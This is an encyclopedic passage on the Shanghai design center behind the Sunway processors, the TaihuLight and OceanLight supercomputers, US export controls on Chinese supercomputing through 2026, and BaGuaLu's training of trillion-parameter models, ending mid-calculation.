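# The Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center: Sunway processors and US export controls

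## The design center, its processors and the first Sunway supercomputers, to 2016

The Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center (the design center) is a state-backed organization that designs computer processors in the Zhangjiang Hi-Tech Park, in Shanghai's Pudong district. Its processors and the supercomputers that run on them are called Sunway, or ShenWei. The best known of these supercomputers, Sunway TaihuLight, was the fastest in the world from June 2016 to June 2018. In April 2021 the United States added the design center to its Entity List, a list of foreign organizations that may receive US-controlled goods only under license. A much faster Sunway machine was already running by then, and researchers have since used it to test the training of very large AI models. The Sunway program has therefore become a common example in arguments over whether export controls can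 hold back China's computing power.

### Measuring a supercomputer

Computer speed is usually measured in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. A GFLOPS is 10^9 FLOPS, a TFLOPS 10^12, a PFLOPS (petaflop/s) 10^15 and an EFLOPS (exaflop/s) 10^18. A machine's theoretical peak performance is the number of cores multiplied by the operations each core can finish per clock cycle and by the number of clock cycles per second. Sustained performance is the speed of an actual program, which is lower, often much lower, because cores spend part of their time waiting for data.

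A FLOPS figure also means little unless the number format is known. FP64 stores each number in 64 bits, enough for about 16 decimal digits, and FP32 in 32 bits, enough for about seven. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 keeps fewer digits to cover the same range of magnitudes as FP32. Scientific simulations mostly need FP64 because rounding errors accumulate over millions of steps. AI training works with 16 bits or fewer, and many chips run several times faster in these short formats.

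The TOP500, published every June and November, ranks the 500 fastest known supercomputers by their sustained FP64 speed on one program, Linpack. The program solves the equations Ax = b for a dense matrix A, one with few or no zeros, according to *International HPC Activities*, a September 2016 slide deck by Jack Dongarra of the University of Tennessee, who helps compile the list. Solving n equations this way takes roughly ⅔n³ operations on only n² numbers, so on a large problem the computer reuses each number many times. A computer with fast arithmetic can therefore score well on Linpack even if its memory is slow, which matters a good deal for the Sunway machines.

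### Who does what

The design center supplies the processors, the National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology (NRCPC) builds supercomputers around them, and national supercomputing centers run the machines for scientists and companies. Dongarra identifies the design center as TaihuLight's processor vendor and NRCPC as its system vendor. TaihuLight's host is the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi, a joint undertaking of Tsinghua University, the city of Wuxi and Jiangsu province.

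Hu, Zhang and Fu (2015), in *An introduction to CPU and DSP design in China*, also credit the ShenWei processors to the "National High Performance IC (Shanghai) Design Center", evidently the same body under a slightly different name. All three worked at the institute behind Loongson, a competing line of Chinese processors, which makes the credit more persuasive. Press accounts are less precise. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, says NRCPC developed TaihuLight's processor and the design center manufactured it. The manufacturing claim is almost certainly a mistake, since a design center is not a chip factory. WikiChip's *SunWay*, a page in an online processor reference, names the Chinese contract manufacturer SMIC as the maker of the series. That is plausible, but a one-word entry is weak evidence.

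Little is on record about how the design center began. The South China Morning Post's *China's blacklisted supercomputer organisations*, an explainer on the 2021 US listing, dates its founding to 2003 and places it under Shanghai's municipal science and technology commission. A single newspaper article is limited evidence, but the date fits the rest of the chronology. According to Hu and colleagues, Chinese processor development began under the 2001–2005 five-year plan, funded mainly by the 863 Program, a national high-technology fund. The first ShenWei chip followed in 2006.

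Some online reference works attribute the Sunway chips to a different organization. WikiChip's *National High-Performance IC Design Center* describes a body that the science ministry and the Shanghai government opened in February 2000, at 1388 Zhangdong Road. Its Chinese name, 上海集成电路技术与产业促进中心, means roughly "Shanghai Center for Promoting Integrated Circuit Technology and Industry", and it is abbreviated ICC. According to the page, it exists to help start-ups, with low-cost facilities, design tools and shared production runs that cut the price of a prototype. A 2004 press release, *Shanghai Research Center for Integrated Circuit Design and Cadence Introduce New CPU/DSP*, is consistent with that role, as the ICC and Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, were offering other designers a ready-made method for developing chips.

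The design center's addresses differ from the promotion center's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) lists the design center at 399 Bisheng Road and 428 Zhangheng Road, with "Shenwei Micro" as an alias. The two centers have most likely been confused. WikiChip's page joins the design center's English name to the promotion center's Chinese name and credits the combination with the Sunway processors. Because the centers have separate addresses, founding dates and lines of work, it is safer to treat them as two organizations, and the design center as the one that makes Sunway chips.

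The design center's relation to the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology in Wuxi, which the United States had listed in 2019, is less clear. insideHPC's *China Leads TOP500 with Home-grown Technology* (2016) reports that the "Jiāngnán Computing Lab" had been developing its own ShenWei processors since at least 2006, and Dongarra labels the whole ShenWei effort "Jiangnan". Research papers also suggest that Jiangnan was involved. *一种面向高性能计算的自主众核处理器结构* ("A homegrown many-core processor architecture for high-performance computing"; Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2015), submitted in October 2014, describes a design with four managing cores and 256 computing cores, exactly the layout of TaihuLight's chip. It lists a state laboratory in Wuxi and NRCPC as affiliations, not the design center. Two of its signatories, Zheng Fang and Li Hongliang, give the Jiangnan Institute as their address in *面向智能计算的国产众核处理器架构研究*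 (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2019), a paper on using such chips for AI.

The authorship of the two papers suggests that engineers in Wuxi worked out the architecture and the design center turned it into a chip that a factory could make. Neither paper describes a formal tie between the institute and the design center.

### From SW-1 to BlueLight

The Sunway name is older than the Sunway processors. *Sunway TaihuLight* (Fu, 2017) identifies the first machine in the series as Sunway-I, a 1998 supercomputer for China's weather service that used commercial processors. It reached 0.384 TFLOPS and ranked 48th on the TOP500.

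The first homegrown processor, SW-1, appeared in 2006 with a single core running at about 900 MHz. Little has been published about its successor, SW-2, but the third generation, the SW1600, is much better documented. It had 16 cores and used a 65-nanometer manufacturing process (a label for a generation of chip-making technology, with smaller numbers being newer). Hu and colleagues give it a peak of 140.8 GFLOPS at 1.1 GHz, on less than 50 watts. That peak is consistent with each core finishing eight operations per clock cycle (16 × 8 × 1.1 = 140.8).

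NRCPC put more than 8,700 of these chips into Sunway BlueLight, which went to the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan in 2011. TOP500's *National Supercomputing Center in Jinan* lists 137,200 cores, or 8,575 chips, at a reduced clock speed of 975 MHz. That gives a peak of 1.07 PFLOPS, and the machine sustained about 74 percent of it, 796 TFLOPS, on Linpack. BlueLight entered the TOP500 list at number 14 in November 2011 and last appeared in June 2018, at number 420. Its Chinese processors were connected by InfiniBand, an industry-standard network technology.

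BlueLight also set off a dispute about the processor's origin. insideHPC's *Chinese Sunway Bluelight Super is DEC Alpha, One Decade Removed* (2011) reported an analysis by the writer Nebojsa Novakovic, who thought each SW1600 core looked like an improved Alpha 21164A with an added vector unit. Alpha was a line of fast 64-bit processors made in the 1990s by the American company Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Hu and colleagues, however, call the SW1600's instruction set "self-defined". According to The Next Platform's *A Look Inside China's Chart-Topping New Supercomputer*, Dongarra held that the SW1600's successor, the SW26010, is not an Alpha variant, based on answers from the center that had run the benchmarks.

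These claims conflict less than they seem to, because an instruction set is the list of commands a processor accepts, while Novakovic was comparing the internal layout of the cores. Engineers can borrow a layout and write new commands for it, and WikiChip reports that the ShenWei line went through several complete redesigns with different instruction sets. An Alpha influence on the SW1600 is therefore plausible, though the only evidence is resemblance. The best available testimony on the SW26010's instruction set is Dongarra's denial, which depends on what the Chinese side told him. Feldman, writing on the TOP500's own site in 2016, still called the underlying architecture "somewhat of a mystery".

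### The SW26010

TaihuLight's processor was a far bigger chip. *Shenwei-26010* (Hu, Ke and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a development of the SW1600, made with a 28-nanometer process and measuring more than 500 square millimeters.

The SW26010's 260 cores are divided into four core groups. Each group has one managing core, 64 computing cores in an 8-by-8 grid, and a memory controller that connects them to the group's own share of main memory (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2016, *The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer*). The managing core is a complete general-purpose core that handles interrupts, memory management and communication. The computing cores omit most of these functions to leave more of the chip for arithmetic. Supercomputers of the period, such as TaihuLight's predecessor at number one, Tianhe-2, usually paired ordinary processors with separate accelerator chips. The SW26010 puts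 both kinds of core on one chip with a single memory space.

Each SW26010 computing core has 64 KB of "scratchpad" memory in place of an ordinary data cache. In most processors, the hardware automatically keeps recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories. With a scratchpad, the program has to request every copy in and out. Zheng and colleagues had given three reasons for this choice in their 2014 design: the control circuits are simpler, no memory traffic is wasted on data that a cache fetched unnecessarily, and the chip need not keep dozens of caches consistent. The hardware can fetch the next block of data while a core works on the current one. Cores in the same grid can also pass values directly from register to register, without going through main memory.

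Software can imitate a cache in the scratchpad, but Fu and colleagues report that this performs poorly and that programmers mostly have to manage buffers by hand to get good speed.

The chip's peak speed follows from its parts. Its vector instructions work on 256 bits at once, which is four FP64 numbers, and a combined multiply-and-add counts as two operations on each. A computing core therefore finishes 8 operations per tick. A managing core has two such pipelines and finishes 16. At 1.45 GHz, by Karl Rupp's figures, that makes 11.6 GFLOPS for a computing core and 23.2 for a managing core. For the whole chip:

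(256 × 8 + 4 × 16) operations per tick × 1.45 GHz = 2,112 × 1.45 × 10^9 ≈ 3.06 TFLOPS

The slightly higher figure of 3.168 TFLOPS in *Shenwei-26010* is the same sum at 1.5 GHz.

Work on this design began before the United States restricted processor sales to several Chinese supercomputing sites in 2015. Zheng and colleagues had finished a prototype design with a peak above 1 TFLOPS when they submitted their paper in October 2014. Feldman judged that the embargo probably did not change TaihuLight's timetable.

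### Sunway TaihuLight

TaihuLight has one SW26010 in each node. NRCPC grouped 256 nodes into a supernode, four supernodes into a cabinet, and forty cabinets into the full machine, for a total of 40,960 chips and 10,649,600 cores. Each chip has a peak of 3.0624 TFLOPS, which gives the machine a peak of 125.4 PFLOPS. It sustained 93 PFLOPS on Linpack, about 74 percent of peak and almost the same proportion as BlueLight. Tianhe-2, which had led the TOP500 list for three years, sustained 33.9 PFLOPS.

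TaihuLight was also energy-efficient. TOP500's *Highlights* (2016) lists its power use during the Linpack run as 15.371 megawatts, or 6.05 GFLOPS per watt, third on the Green500 ranking of energy efficiency. Tianhe-2 used 17.8 megawatts for about a third of the speed. Feldman pointed out that part of TaihuLight's efficiency came from having very little memory for a machine of its size. It had 1.3 petabytes, less than Japan's K computer, which had roughly a ninth of its Linpack speed. Dongarra gives the total cost as 1.8 billion yuan, about $280 million, including the building and software.

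The machine's processor was more clearly Chinese than its network. Officials told Dongarra that the network was a custom design, but he told The Next Platform that it looked like InfiniBand and that he suspected it might have come from Mellanox, then a leading supplier of that technology.

TaihuLight's main weakness was its memory, in speed even more than in size. Each chip could move 136.5 GB per second to and from main memory, so to keep its cores busy it had to perform about 22 operations for every byte it fetched, or about 180 for every eight-byte FP64 number. Intel's Knights Landing, a many-core chip of similar FP64 speed, needed about 7 per byte, according to Dongarra's comparison. Linpack reuses its data enough to keep the Sunway chip's cores busy, but a lot of scientific software doesn't.

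Dongarra and colleagues devised the HPCG benchmark to reflect such software. It solves equations in which most matrix entries are zero, so it does little arithmetic on each number it reads. TaihuLight reached 0.32 PFLOPS on it, around 0.3 percent of its peak. The Next Platform reported that other leading machines reached about 2 percent of theirs.

Despite that result, TaihuLight was useful for more than benchmarks. Three of the six finalists for the 2016 Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for supercomputer applications, had run on it, and Feldman reported that two of them sustained 30 to 40 PFLOPS. But reaching such speeds took a lot of work. Dongarra noted that unaltered programs would usually run, but only on the managing cores, and badly. Ten people worked on adapting one atmospheric model, and its code grew from 20,000 lines to 100,000.

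People also used the machine for AI. Li and colleagues report that an SW26010 running Caffe, a deep-learning framework, was 1.5 times as fast as an Nvidia K40m, a graphics processor from 2013, and that one group trained a Go-playing network on 256 of the Sunway chips. The K40m is a favorable comparison for the SW26010, because Nvidia soon changed its design. According to the same paper, Nvidia's later V100 had special units that made it about 17 times faster at AI arithmetic than in FP64. The SW26010 ran at the same speed in FP32 as in FP64, so it gained no speed from using shorter numbers. A Sunway peak of 125 PFLOPS was therefore much less useful for AI training than it sounds, at least until the design center's next chip, the SW26010-Pro.

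TaihuLight topped four TOP500 lists in a row before the American machine Summit overtook it in June 2018. Lafayette notes in *National Supercomputing Centre and Sunway TaihuLight* that it still ranked 24th in November 2025, almost ten years after its debut.

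## US export controls on Chinese supercomputing, 2015 to 2026

TaihuLight took first place on the TOP500 list in June 2016, sixteen months after the United States restricted sales to the builder and hosts of its predecessor, Tianhe-2. The dates don't support the common claim that the ban produced TaihuLight, though the ban may have helped the Sunway program in smaller ways. The United States did not restrict the design center itself until 2021, and it considerably expanded the legal reach of that restriction in 2022.

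### The 2015 restrictions and TaihuLight

On February 18, 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the branch of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, added four Chinese organizations to its Entity List (*Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List*, 2015). They were the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which had built the Tianhe supercomputers, and the national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The stated reason was that NUDT had used American processors and circuit boards in Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, two machines that the US government believed served "nuclear explosive activities". The bureau published no evidence for that belief.

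From then on, exporters needed a license to send the four organizations anything covered by US export rules. The bureau would review these applications case by case, a milder policy than the presumption of denial it applied to exports to seven people and firms in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates. But Intel, which had supplied Tianhe-2's processors, said in April 2015 that the Commerce Department had told it in August 2014 to seek a license for certain Chinese supercomputer projects and had then denied its application.

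By that time the Sunway line was nine years old and had already produced BlueLight. Engineers in Wuxi had finished their prototype of the SW26010's layout by October 2014, two months after the warning to Intel and four months before the listing. A 260-core processor takes longer than two months to design, so the work must have begun before the warning. The 2015 listing did not name the design center, the Wuxi supercomputing center or NRCPC, so it did not cut any of them off from American suppliers.

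The ban could still have helped the SW26010 late in its development. After Intel was refused a license, the Chinese government would have had good reason to spend more on a nearly finished Chinese processor and to put it in a bigger machine. This is plausible, but it is a guess about motives, and Feldman doubted that the timetable had changed. The ban had a clearer effect on Tianhe-2, which NUDT eventually upgraded with its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, in place of Intel's. The Matrix-2000 is a much better example than the SW26010 of a Chinese chip that replaced an American one because of the 2015 controls.

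### The Jiangnan Institute, 2019

The controls reached the Sunway program in June 2019. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) named NUDT, the computer maker Sugon and the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology in Wuxi as the leaders of China's work on exascale computers. NUDT was already on the Entity List, and the bureau added the Jiangnan Institute, Sugon and three chip companies connected with Sugon.

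The bureau said it listed Jiangnan because the institute belonged to the 56th Research Institute of the General Staff of the People's Liberation Army and had a mission to support China's military modernization. Unlike the 2015 claim about what ran on the Tianhe machines, this claim about ownership is one an outsider could in principle check. The bureau also tightened its licensing policy. All five newly listed organizations faced a presumption of denial, meaning that officials would refuse a license unless the applicant gave them a reason to grant it.

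The same notice added an alias and four more addresses to NUDT's entry, because the university had been buying goods under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University. A listing applies to a particular organization, so a buyer can try to get around it by using a new name. For the same reason, the listing of the Jiangnan Institute did not stop the design center from buying American goods itself. If engineers at Jiangnan did develop the architecture of the Sunway chips, as their papers suggest, the United States restricted one partner in the work 21 months before the other.

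### The April 2021 listing

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap on April 8, 2021, with a rule that added seven organizations:

- the design center
- Sunway Microelectronics
- Tianjin Phytium Information Technology, a processor designer
- the national supercomputing centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou

With Jinan and Wuxi, the rule covered two of the Sunway program's main customers as well as its chip designer. NRCPC was again missing.

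The design center's entry has two aliases, "Shenwei Micro" and "Shanghai High-Performance IC Design Center". Sunway Microelectronics has a similar name but is a separate entry, with addresses in Chengdu and the aliases Chengdu Shenwei Technology and Chengdu Sunway Technology.

US officials gave the same grounds for all seven organizations. They said the organizations had procured US-origin goods for activities contrary to American interests, and that these activities supported China's military actors, its "destabilizing military modernization efforts, and/or" its programs for weapons of mass destruction. Because of the "and/or", the statement does not specify which of the three each organization supported, so it is unclear whether officials thought the design center was helping to build nuclear weapons, selling processors to the army, or doing something else.

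The legal standard is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", but the bureau does not have to publish those facts, and in this case it published none. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. Adding a name takes a majority vote, and removing one takes a unanimous vote.

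In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021), Secretary Gina Raimondo said supercomputing was vital for "many – perhaps almost all – modern weapons", such as nuclear and hypersonic weapons. That is a good reason to worry about supercomputers in general, but it isn't specific to the design center. Neither the press release nor the rule mentions AI, although the Sunway listings now come up regularly in arguments about AI.

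In October 2022 the bureau gave somewhat more detail about the seven organizations, writing that computing facilities like theirs were used to design stealth technologies, space planes, hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons. This description fits the four supercomputing centers better than a chip designer, which makes processors for such facilities but does not run them.

Exporters needed a license for all items subject to US export rules, no license exceptions applied, and officials would review every application with a presumption of denial. A savings clause let through goods already on their way to a port of export on April 8 under an actual order.

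China's foreign ministry responded by accusing the United States of misusing its power to suppress Chinese technology companies, and promised "necessary measures" to protect them. It announced no specific retaliation over the seven. China has since built up a similar export control list of its own. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce added 16 American entities to that list in April 2025 and banned sales to them of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

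### What a listing can reach

The license requirement that comes with a listing applies to "items subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations). These include goods, software and technical know-how in the United States, US-origin items anywhere in the world, and foreign-made goods with enough controlled American content, generally more than 25 percent by value when the destination is China.

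Design software is probably the most important restricted item for a processor designer. Engineers use it to turn an architecture into a layout of billions of transistors and to check that the layout will work, and American companies dominate the market. After April 2021, the design center could not lawfully obtain new American design software, or updates to what it already had, without a license, and applications faced a presumption of denial. The same restriction applied to American test equipment, network components and technical support. Software already installed on the center's computers kept working, and published research and open-source software mostly fall outside the regulations.

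A processor that a Taiwanese company makes to a Chinese design is a foreign product and may contain no American parts. In 2021 the listing alone did not bring such a chip under US rules, even if the factory used many American machines. The United States had already closed this gap for the telecommunications company Huawei with a foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to some goods made abroad with US technology. But that rule applied only to entries marked with footnote 1, and none of the seven entries of April 2021 had that mark.

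The distinction mattered most for Phytium. Its advanced processors came from TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, based in Taiwan. TSMC reportedly stopped taking new orders from Phytium soon after the listing, even though the rule did not clearly require it to. TSMC depends on American equipment and customers, so it had good reason to be more careful than the law required.

If SMIC makes the design center's chips, as WikiChip's entry suggests, the center was less exposed to the 2021 listing. Using a Chinese factory would fit the program's long effort to avoid foreign suppliers. The listing could make the center's design work harder but could not directly stop SMIC from making the chips. The United States could target production more effectively through SMIC, which it had put on the Entity List in December 2020. That earlier listing restricted the American equipment SMIC could buy.

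### The October 2022 controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) extended a foreign direct product rule to the design center. It added a new designation, footnote 4, to 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List. These included the design center, the Jiangnan Institute, Sunway Microelectronics, Phytium, NUDT, seven national supercomputing centers, and AI companies such as SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek.

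A foreign-made item falls under the footnote 4 rule if it meets two conditions:

1. *How it was made.* The item is the direct product of certain kinds of US technology or software, or it comes from a plant that has a major component which is itself the direct product of such technology.
2. *Who it is for.* The supplier knows that a footnote 4 organization is a party to the transaction, or that the item will go into, or help to develop or produce, a part or piece of equipment that such an organization makes, buys or orders.

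If the design center sent TSMC the layout of a new processor to manufacture, TSMC would need a US license to deliver the chips, even if no American company took part in the sale. TSMC makes chips with machines that rely on American technology, which meets the first condition, and the center would have placed the order, which meets the second. A South Korean maker of memory chips would also need a license if it knew its products were going into a computer for the Wuxi center.

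The rule also formally covers factories in China, because it applies to transfers within a country as well as exports. A Shanghai factory with the relevant American machines would need US permission to deliver finished Sunway chips to a customer in the same city. It would be very unlikely to ask, and US officials cannot easily see such a transfer. Their main leverage over the factory is its need for more equipment, spare parts and servicing. The October 2022 rule also targeted that need by adding license requirements for goods and American personnel that help Chinese factories make advanced chips.

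The bureau explained that many supercomputer parts based on US technology "are not produced in the United States", so ordinary export controls would not do enough to limit the American contribution. It was in effect admitting that the earlier listings left a large gap in coverage.

A second set of controls in the same rule applies to supercomputers regardless of who owns them. The bureau defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 PFLOPS in FP64, or 200 PFLOPS in FP32, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic meters). TaihuLight meets the FP64 threshold, but BlueLight's peak is far too low to qualify.

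Under these controls, a supplier needs a license for a wide range of goods if it knows they are for the design, construction, operation, maintenance or repair of such a machine in China. Another foreign direct product rule extends the requirement to many foreign-made goods. There are no license exceptions, and officials review most applications under a presumption of denial, which discourages suppliers from applying. The controls would therefore affect NRCPC whenever it built a large enough machine, even though the listings of 2015, 2019 and 2021 do not name it. The bureau expected the section containing this control to bring in only five more license applications a year, compared with 1,600 for its new restrictions on advanced chips.

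AI is prominent in the 2022 rule but not in the 2021 one. The bureau wrote that China was rapidly developing exascale supercomputers and intended to lead the world in AI by 2030, and that both technologies could improve its weapons, military planning and surveillance. The design center had therefore been on the list for a year and a half before the bureau stated any connection between its controls on the center and AI, and even then the argument was about China's computing power as a whole.

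### The position in December 2026

The design center is very probably still on the Entity List. The strongest evidence is the October 2022 rule, which names the center and tightens the terms of its entry. Removing it would also require a unanimous vote. The footnote 4 designation was still in use in September 2025, when officials applied it to Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics and Sino IC Technology for their part in producing high-performance computing chips, including chips for AI (Federal Register, 2025).

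It is less settled whether the restrictions extend to companies that the center owns. On September 30, 2025, the United States issued a rule on affiliates that would automatically apply the same restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed organizations, even if the company itself was not listed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) summarized the rule when it suspended it that November. The rule would have made it much harder for a listed organization to buy through a subsidiary, but it would not have extended the restrictions from a listed company to its owners.

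The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the date to January 10, 2027. On November 9, Xinhua reported that China would extend the suspension of its controls on the 16 American entities by two months, to implement what the two countries had agreed in trade talks. The matching periods suggest that each government is suspending its controls in exchange for the other doing the same. For now, a subsidiary of the design center that is not itself on the list isn't subject to the center's restrictions, but a supplier still needs a license if it knows that the goods will end up with the center.

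The US government tightened other controls in the same month. Under an existing rule, chip factories must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-center chip unless they can show otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reduced the ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a restricted country. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the American law firm Morrison Foerster, this also applies when the designer's ultimate parent company is in such a country. The change has little effect on the design center, because footnote 4 already restricts its access to factories like TSMC. It matters more for Chinese designers that are not on the list, including any that might place an order on a listed organization's behalf.

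The rest of the November 2026 rule is mainly about computers outside China. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced AI chips to any data center in the world that they know will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on. In 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 0.75 EFLOPS. These provisions can limit how much American computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, but they do not affect machines in China that run on Chinese processors.

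## The exascale Sunway machine and the training of very large models, 2021 to 2026

The United States listed the design center in April 2021, about a month after a new Sunway supercomputer had reportedly passed one exaflop/s. Its users call it the New Generation Sunway Supercomputer, and the press calls it OceanLight. By early 2022 researchers had run AI models on it with up to 174 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, or about a thousand times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020. The largest runs only tested how big a model the machine could hold and how fast it could process the model, and did not produce a usable one.

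### The SW26010-Pro

OceanLight's processor, the SW26010-Pro, is an enlarged version of TaihuLight's, with six 65-core groups instead of four, for a total of 390 cores. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) calls it the SW26010P, and *TensorMD* (2023), a paper on simulating atoms with machine learning, uses "SW39000" for what is evidently the same chip. SMIC makes the chip with a 14-nanometer process, according to The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech*, which gives no source for this.

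*Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) lists the chip's peak as 13.824 TFLOPS in FP64 and 55.296 in FP16. The FP64 figure follows from the layout. The chip's vector instructions work on 512 bits at once, twice as many as before, so a computing core finishes 16 FP64 operations per tick instead of 8. A clock speed of 2.25 GHz then reproduces the published peak exactly:

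384 computing cores × 16 operations per tick × 2.25 GHz = 13.824 TFLOPS

*TensorMD* gives a slightly lower clock speed of 2.15 GHz. The Next Platform reports a slightly higher peak of 14.03 TFLOPS, which probably includes the six managing cores.

The faster 16-bit arithmetic is the more important change for AI. At 16-bit precision, the SW26010-Pro fits 32 numbers into each vector and runs four times as fast as in FP64. FP32 is no faster than FP64, as on the SW26010.

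Memory speed increased less than computing speed. Each chip has 96 GB of memory, about three times as much as TaihuLight's chips, and can move 307.2 GB per second. To run at full speed in FP64, it has to perform 45 operations for every byte it fetches, twice as many as TaihuLight's chips, and in 16-bit formats 180. The designers enlarged each computing core's scratchpad from 64 KB to 256 KB, which lets a well-written program reuse more data before going back to main memory. Cores in the same grid can also copy data directly between their scratchpads.

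### OceanLight and the TOP500

OceanLight has one chip per node and, like TaihuLight, groups its nodes in sets of 256. All the nodes in a group can communicate at full speed at the same time. Traffic between groups is slower because each group's 256 nodes share the capacity of 48 links. If they all send data to other groups at once, each gets about 19 percent of its normal speed. *New Sunway*, an online reference page about the machine, also describes a separate network that carries data to and from storage.

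The reported Linpack result comes from an October 2021 article in The Next Platform, *China Has Already Reached Exascale – On Two Separate Systems*. It cited an anonymous source who said the machine had sustained 1.05 EFLOPS in March 2021, out of a peak of 1.3. The sustained speed was about twice the peak of Japan's Fugaku, then first on the TOP500, so OceanLight would have easily taken first place, but it has never appeared on the list.

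The TOP500 depends on voluntary submissions, and The Independent's *China achieves 'brain-scale' AI with latest supercomputer* reported in 2022 that Chinese institutions had stopped sending in results. Western supercomputing specialists have usually attributed this to political tension, because a record score would draw attention to the program and might bring more sanctions. This explanation is still a guess about motives, but it fits the dates, since results from a March test would have been ready for the June 2021 list, two months after the US listings.

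Liu and colleagues provided better evidence than the anonymous report that the machine is exascale. They used 107,520 chips, with 41.9 million cores, to simulate random quantum circuits, a task Google had chosen to show the advantage of its Sycamore quantum computer. Google had estimated that a conventional supercomputer would need 10,000 years to match Sycamore's 200-second run, but the Sunway team needed 304 seconds. On a larger circuit, their program sustained 1.2 EFLOPS in FP32 and 4.4 EFLOPS in a mixture of FP32 and FP16, roughly 80 and 74 percent of the machine's peaks in those modes.

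The task suited the machine unusually well because the team could split the calculation into pieces small enough for two core groups, so the chips rarely had to wait for each other's data. Training a large AI model requires much more communication between chips.

### How BaGuaLu works

*BaGuaLu* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest published attempt to train AI models on OceanLight. The team came from Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Zhejiang Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They used their training software, also called BaGuaLu ("alchemist's pot"), to train mixture-of-experts models, in which most of the parameters belong to many separate sub-networks called experts. A small router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them.

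BaGuaLu spreads the experts over the machine's chips, so it has to send tokens to the chips that hold their experts and then send the results back. Chips that hold copies of the same parameters also have to communicate. They process different data, and after each step they have to average their gradients, the corrections each chip has computed from its own data.

BaGuaLu runs one process, an independent copy of the program, on each chip. Sunway programs often run one on each of a chip's six core groups, which on 96,000 chips would make 576,000 processes with 16 GB of memory each. With one process per chip, each process can use all 96 GB of the chip's memory and has a sixth as many other processes to exchange tokens with.

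The next technique, MoDa, averages gradients over the fast links inside each group of 256 nodes and sends expert traffic over the slower links between groups. In the team's comparison, this arrangement reached 386 PFLOPS, while the reverse assignment reached 235 PFLOPS. This is probably because averaging gradients moves more data. Every parameter has a gradient, so a chip with large experts has many to average, while expert traffic consists only of the tokens' data.

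Popular experts cause a different problem, because every other chip has to wait for the one with the most tokens. A load-balancing method called SWIPE limits how many tokens each expert can receive and sends the rest to experts that still have room. This keeps the chips equally busy, but some tokens go to an expert that the router scored lower.

BaGuaLu also saves memory and time in the optimizer, the part of the program that uses the gradients to update the parameters. An optimizer keeps several extra numbers for every parameter. When many chips hold the same parameters, each normally stores the same extra numbers and does the same update. BaGuaLu's optimizer, ParO, divides the storage and the updates among the chips, which then share the results.

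The BaGuaLu team chose the number format layer by layer. Sixteen-bit arithmetic is four times as fast as FP32 on this chip, but its rounding errors can make training unstable. BaGuaLu therefore uses FP32 for the layers sensitive to these errors and 16 bits for the rest.

### What the team trained

Ma and colleagues measured three model sizes on 96,000 chips, which have a combined 16-bit peak of 5.31 EFLOPS.

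| Parameters | Sustained speed | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1.93 trillion | 1.18 EFLOPS | 22% |
| 14.5 trillion | 1.002 EFLOPS | 19% |
| 174 trillion | 0.23 EFLOPS | 4% |

These percentages slightly understate the machine's efficiency, because some of the arithmetic was in FP32 and could not have run at the 16-bit peak. The machine was still far less efficient here than in the quantum simulation. Nevertheless, sustaining an exaflop/s on a 14.5-trillion-parameter model was a considerable feat of programming, given the slow memory and the narrow links between groups.

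The team published little about how well the models learned. Their loss curve, which plots prediction error during training, covers 500 steps of the 1.93-trillion-parameter model on half the machine. That is enough to check that the software works and the error is falling. Finished language models have typically trained for tens or hundreds of thousands of steps.

The 174-trillion-parameter model was a test of capacity. It had only three layers, whereas large language models normally have dozens, and it got its size from 96,000 experts, as many as there were chips.

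The Next Platform doubted that such a model could fit on the machine at all. It took 14.5 trillion parameters to be the most that 96,000 nodes could hold in FP32, and calculated that even a larger machine would need 4-bit numbers to get past 174 trillion. But the 14.5-trillion-parameter model came nowhere near filling the memory. Training in mixed precision commonly takes 16 bytes per parameter: two for the 16-bit value, two for its gradient, four for a more exact FP32 copy and eight for the optimizer's extra numbers. For the largest model, that makes

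174 × 10^12 parameters × 16 bytes ÷ 96,000 nodes ≈ 29 GB per node

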